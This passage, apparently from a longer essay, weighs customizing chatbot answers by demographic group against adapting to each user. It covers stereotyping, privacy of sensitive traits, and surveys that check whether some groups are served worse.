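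A demographic label can also be less intrusive than a record of a person's preferences, depending on what each reveals. A country or an age band reveals much less than 20 ratings of answers about illness, money and marriage. But religion, ethnicity and politics are among the most sensitive facts about a person, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives them special protection. A record of whether someone likes short answers is harmless by comparison, and the user can inspect and delete it.

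Finally, a developer can test ten group versions before release but not ten million personal ones. This is particularly useful for safety, as a personal version might learn to give a user harmful answers because the user likes them. But the developer can get much of the same protection by setting fixed limits on every personal version.

### Arguments against group versions, and replies

The main objection is that customizing by group stereotypes people. Beatriz gets a religious reply because she is Catholic. If a developer relies on a language model to guess what Catholics want, the model may exaggerate or invent the difference, as the tests of demographic prompting found. A defender can reply that the developer should measure the group's preferences instead, and should treat the label as a first guess that the user's own choices soon override. This answers much of the objection but does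 not address the harm done by the first guess.

The harm from customizing by group depends on how badly a wrong guess affects someone, as well as how often the guess is wrong. In the running example, 60% of women with Beatriz's profile prefer the religious reply. Showing it to all of them is worthwhile only if the other 40% each lose, on average, less than 1.5 times what the 60% each gain (0.6/0.4). If an unwanted prayer upsets a grieving person more than a missing one disappoints her, the secular reply may be the better default even though most of the group prefers the religious one.

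Customizing by group also creates new minorities. The universal default served the secular Catholic well, but she now gets an answer chosen for more devout Catholics. Dividing the group further helps her only if the developer has enough data on the smaller group, and CommunityBench's results on small forums suggest that accuracy can fall quickly for small groups. Defenders of group defaults can point out that every default disappoints somebody and that this one disappoints 40% instead of 60%. That is a good argument against a single universal default but a poor one against learning from each user, which could suit both her and more devout Catholics.

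A third objection is that customizing by religion or politics requires the developer to collect or infer users' affiliations, and a leak could endanger users in places where those affiliations are unpopular. A developer can avoid this by asking about the preference instead. "Do you want religious content in replies about loss?" is a less sensitive question than "What is your religion?" and better predicts what the user wants in those replies. But a sign-up form can include only a few such questions, and for topics it doesn't cover, a coarse label such as country may still be the best predictor available.

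### Adapting to people and checking on groups

These objections do not apply to checking whether a chatbot serves some groups worse than others. Suppose a default answer suits 70% of one group and 60% of another. This gap is no reason to show the groups different answers, but it leaves 100,000 more people dissatisfied per million in the second group than if the answer suited 70% of them too.

Detecting that gap takes far less information than predicting one person's preferences. A researcher who surveys about 350 people from each group has an 80% chance of detecting it. Surveying that many people in each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity would take about 10,500 people, fewer than half the number in Prolific's comparison of chatbots. The participants can be paid volunteers who agree to state their religion or ethnicity for the survey, so the product doesn't need to ask its users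 for this information or store it.

A developer who adapts only to individuals needs such checks too. A system that learns from past ratings may learn fastest about people whose tastes are common in its training data, so it could serve a minority badly without using a demographic label. Removing demographic data from the product would not prevent this, and developers who also removed it from the evaluation would not see the problem. Ali and colleagues call for periodic audits to identify which groups dominate the feedback and which technical choices suppress minority voices.

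The right response to a gap between groups depends on its cause. If the chatbot misunderstands a dialect, the developer should teach it the dialect, which helps everyone who writes in it, whatever their ethnicity. If the raters all came from one group, the developer can recruit others. A group version makes sense only if most of the group wants a different answer to the same question, and then mainly as a starting point for users who haven't yet rated anything.
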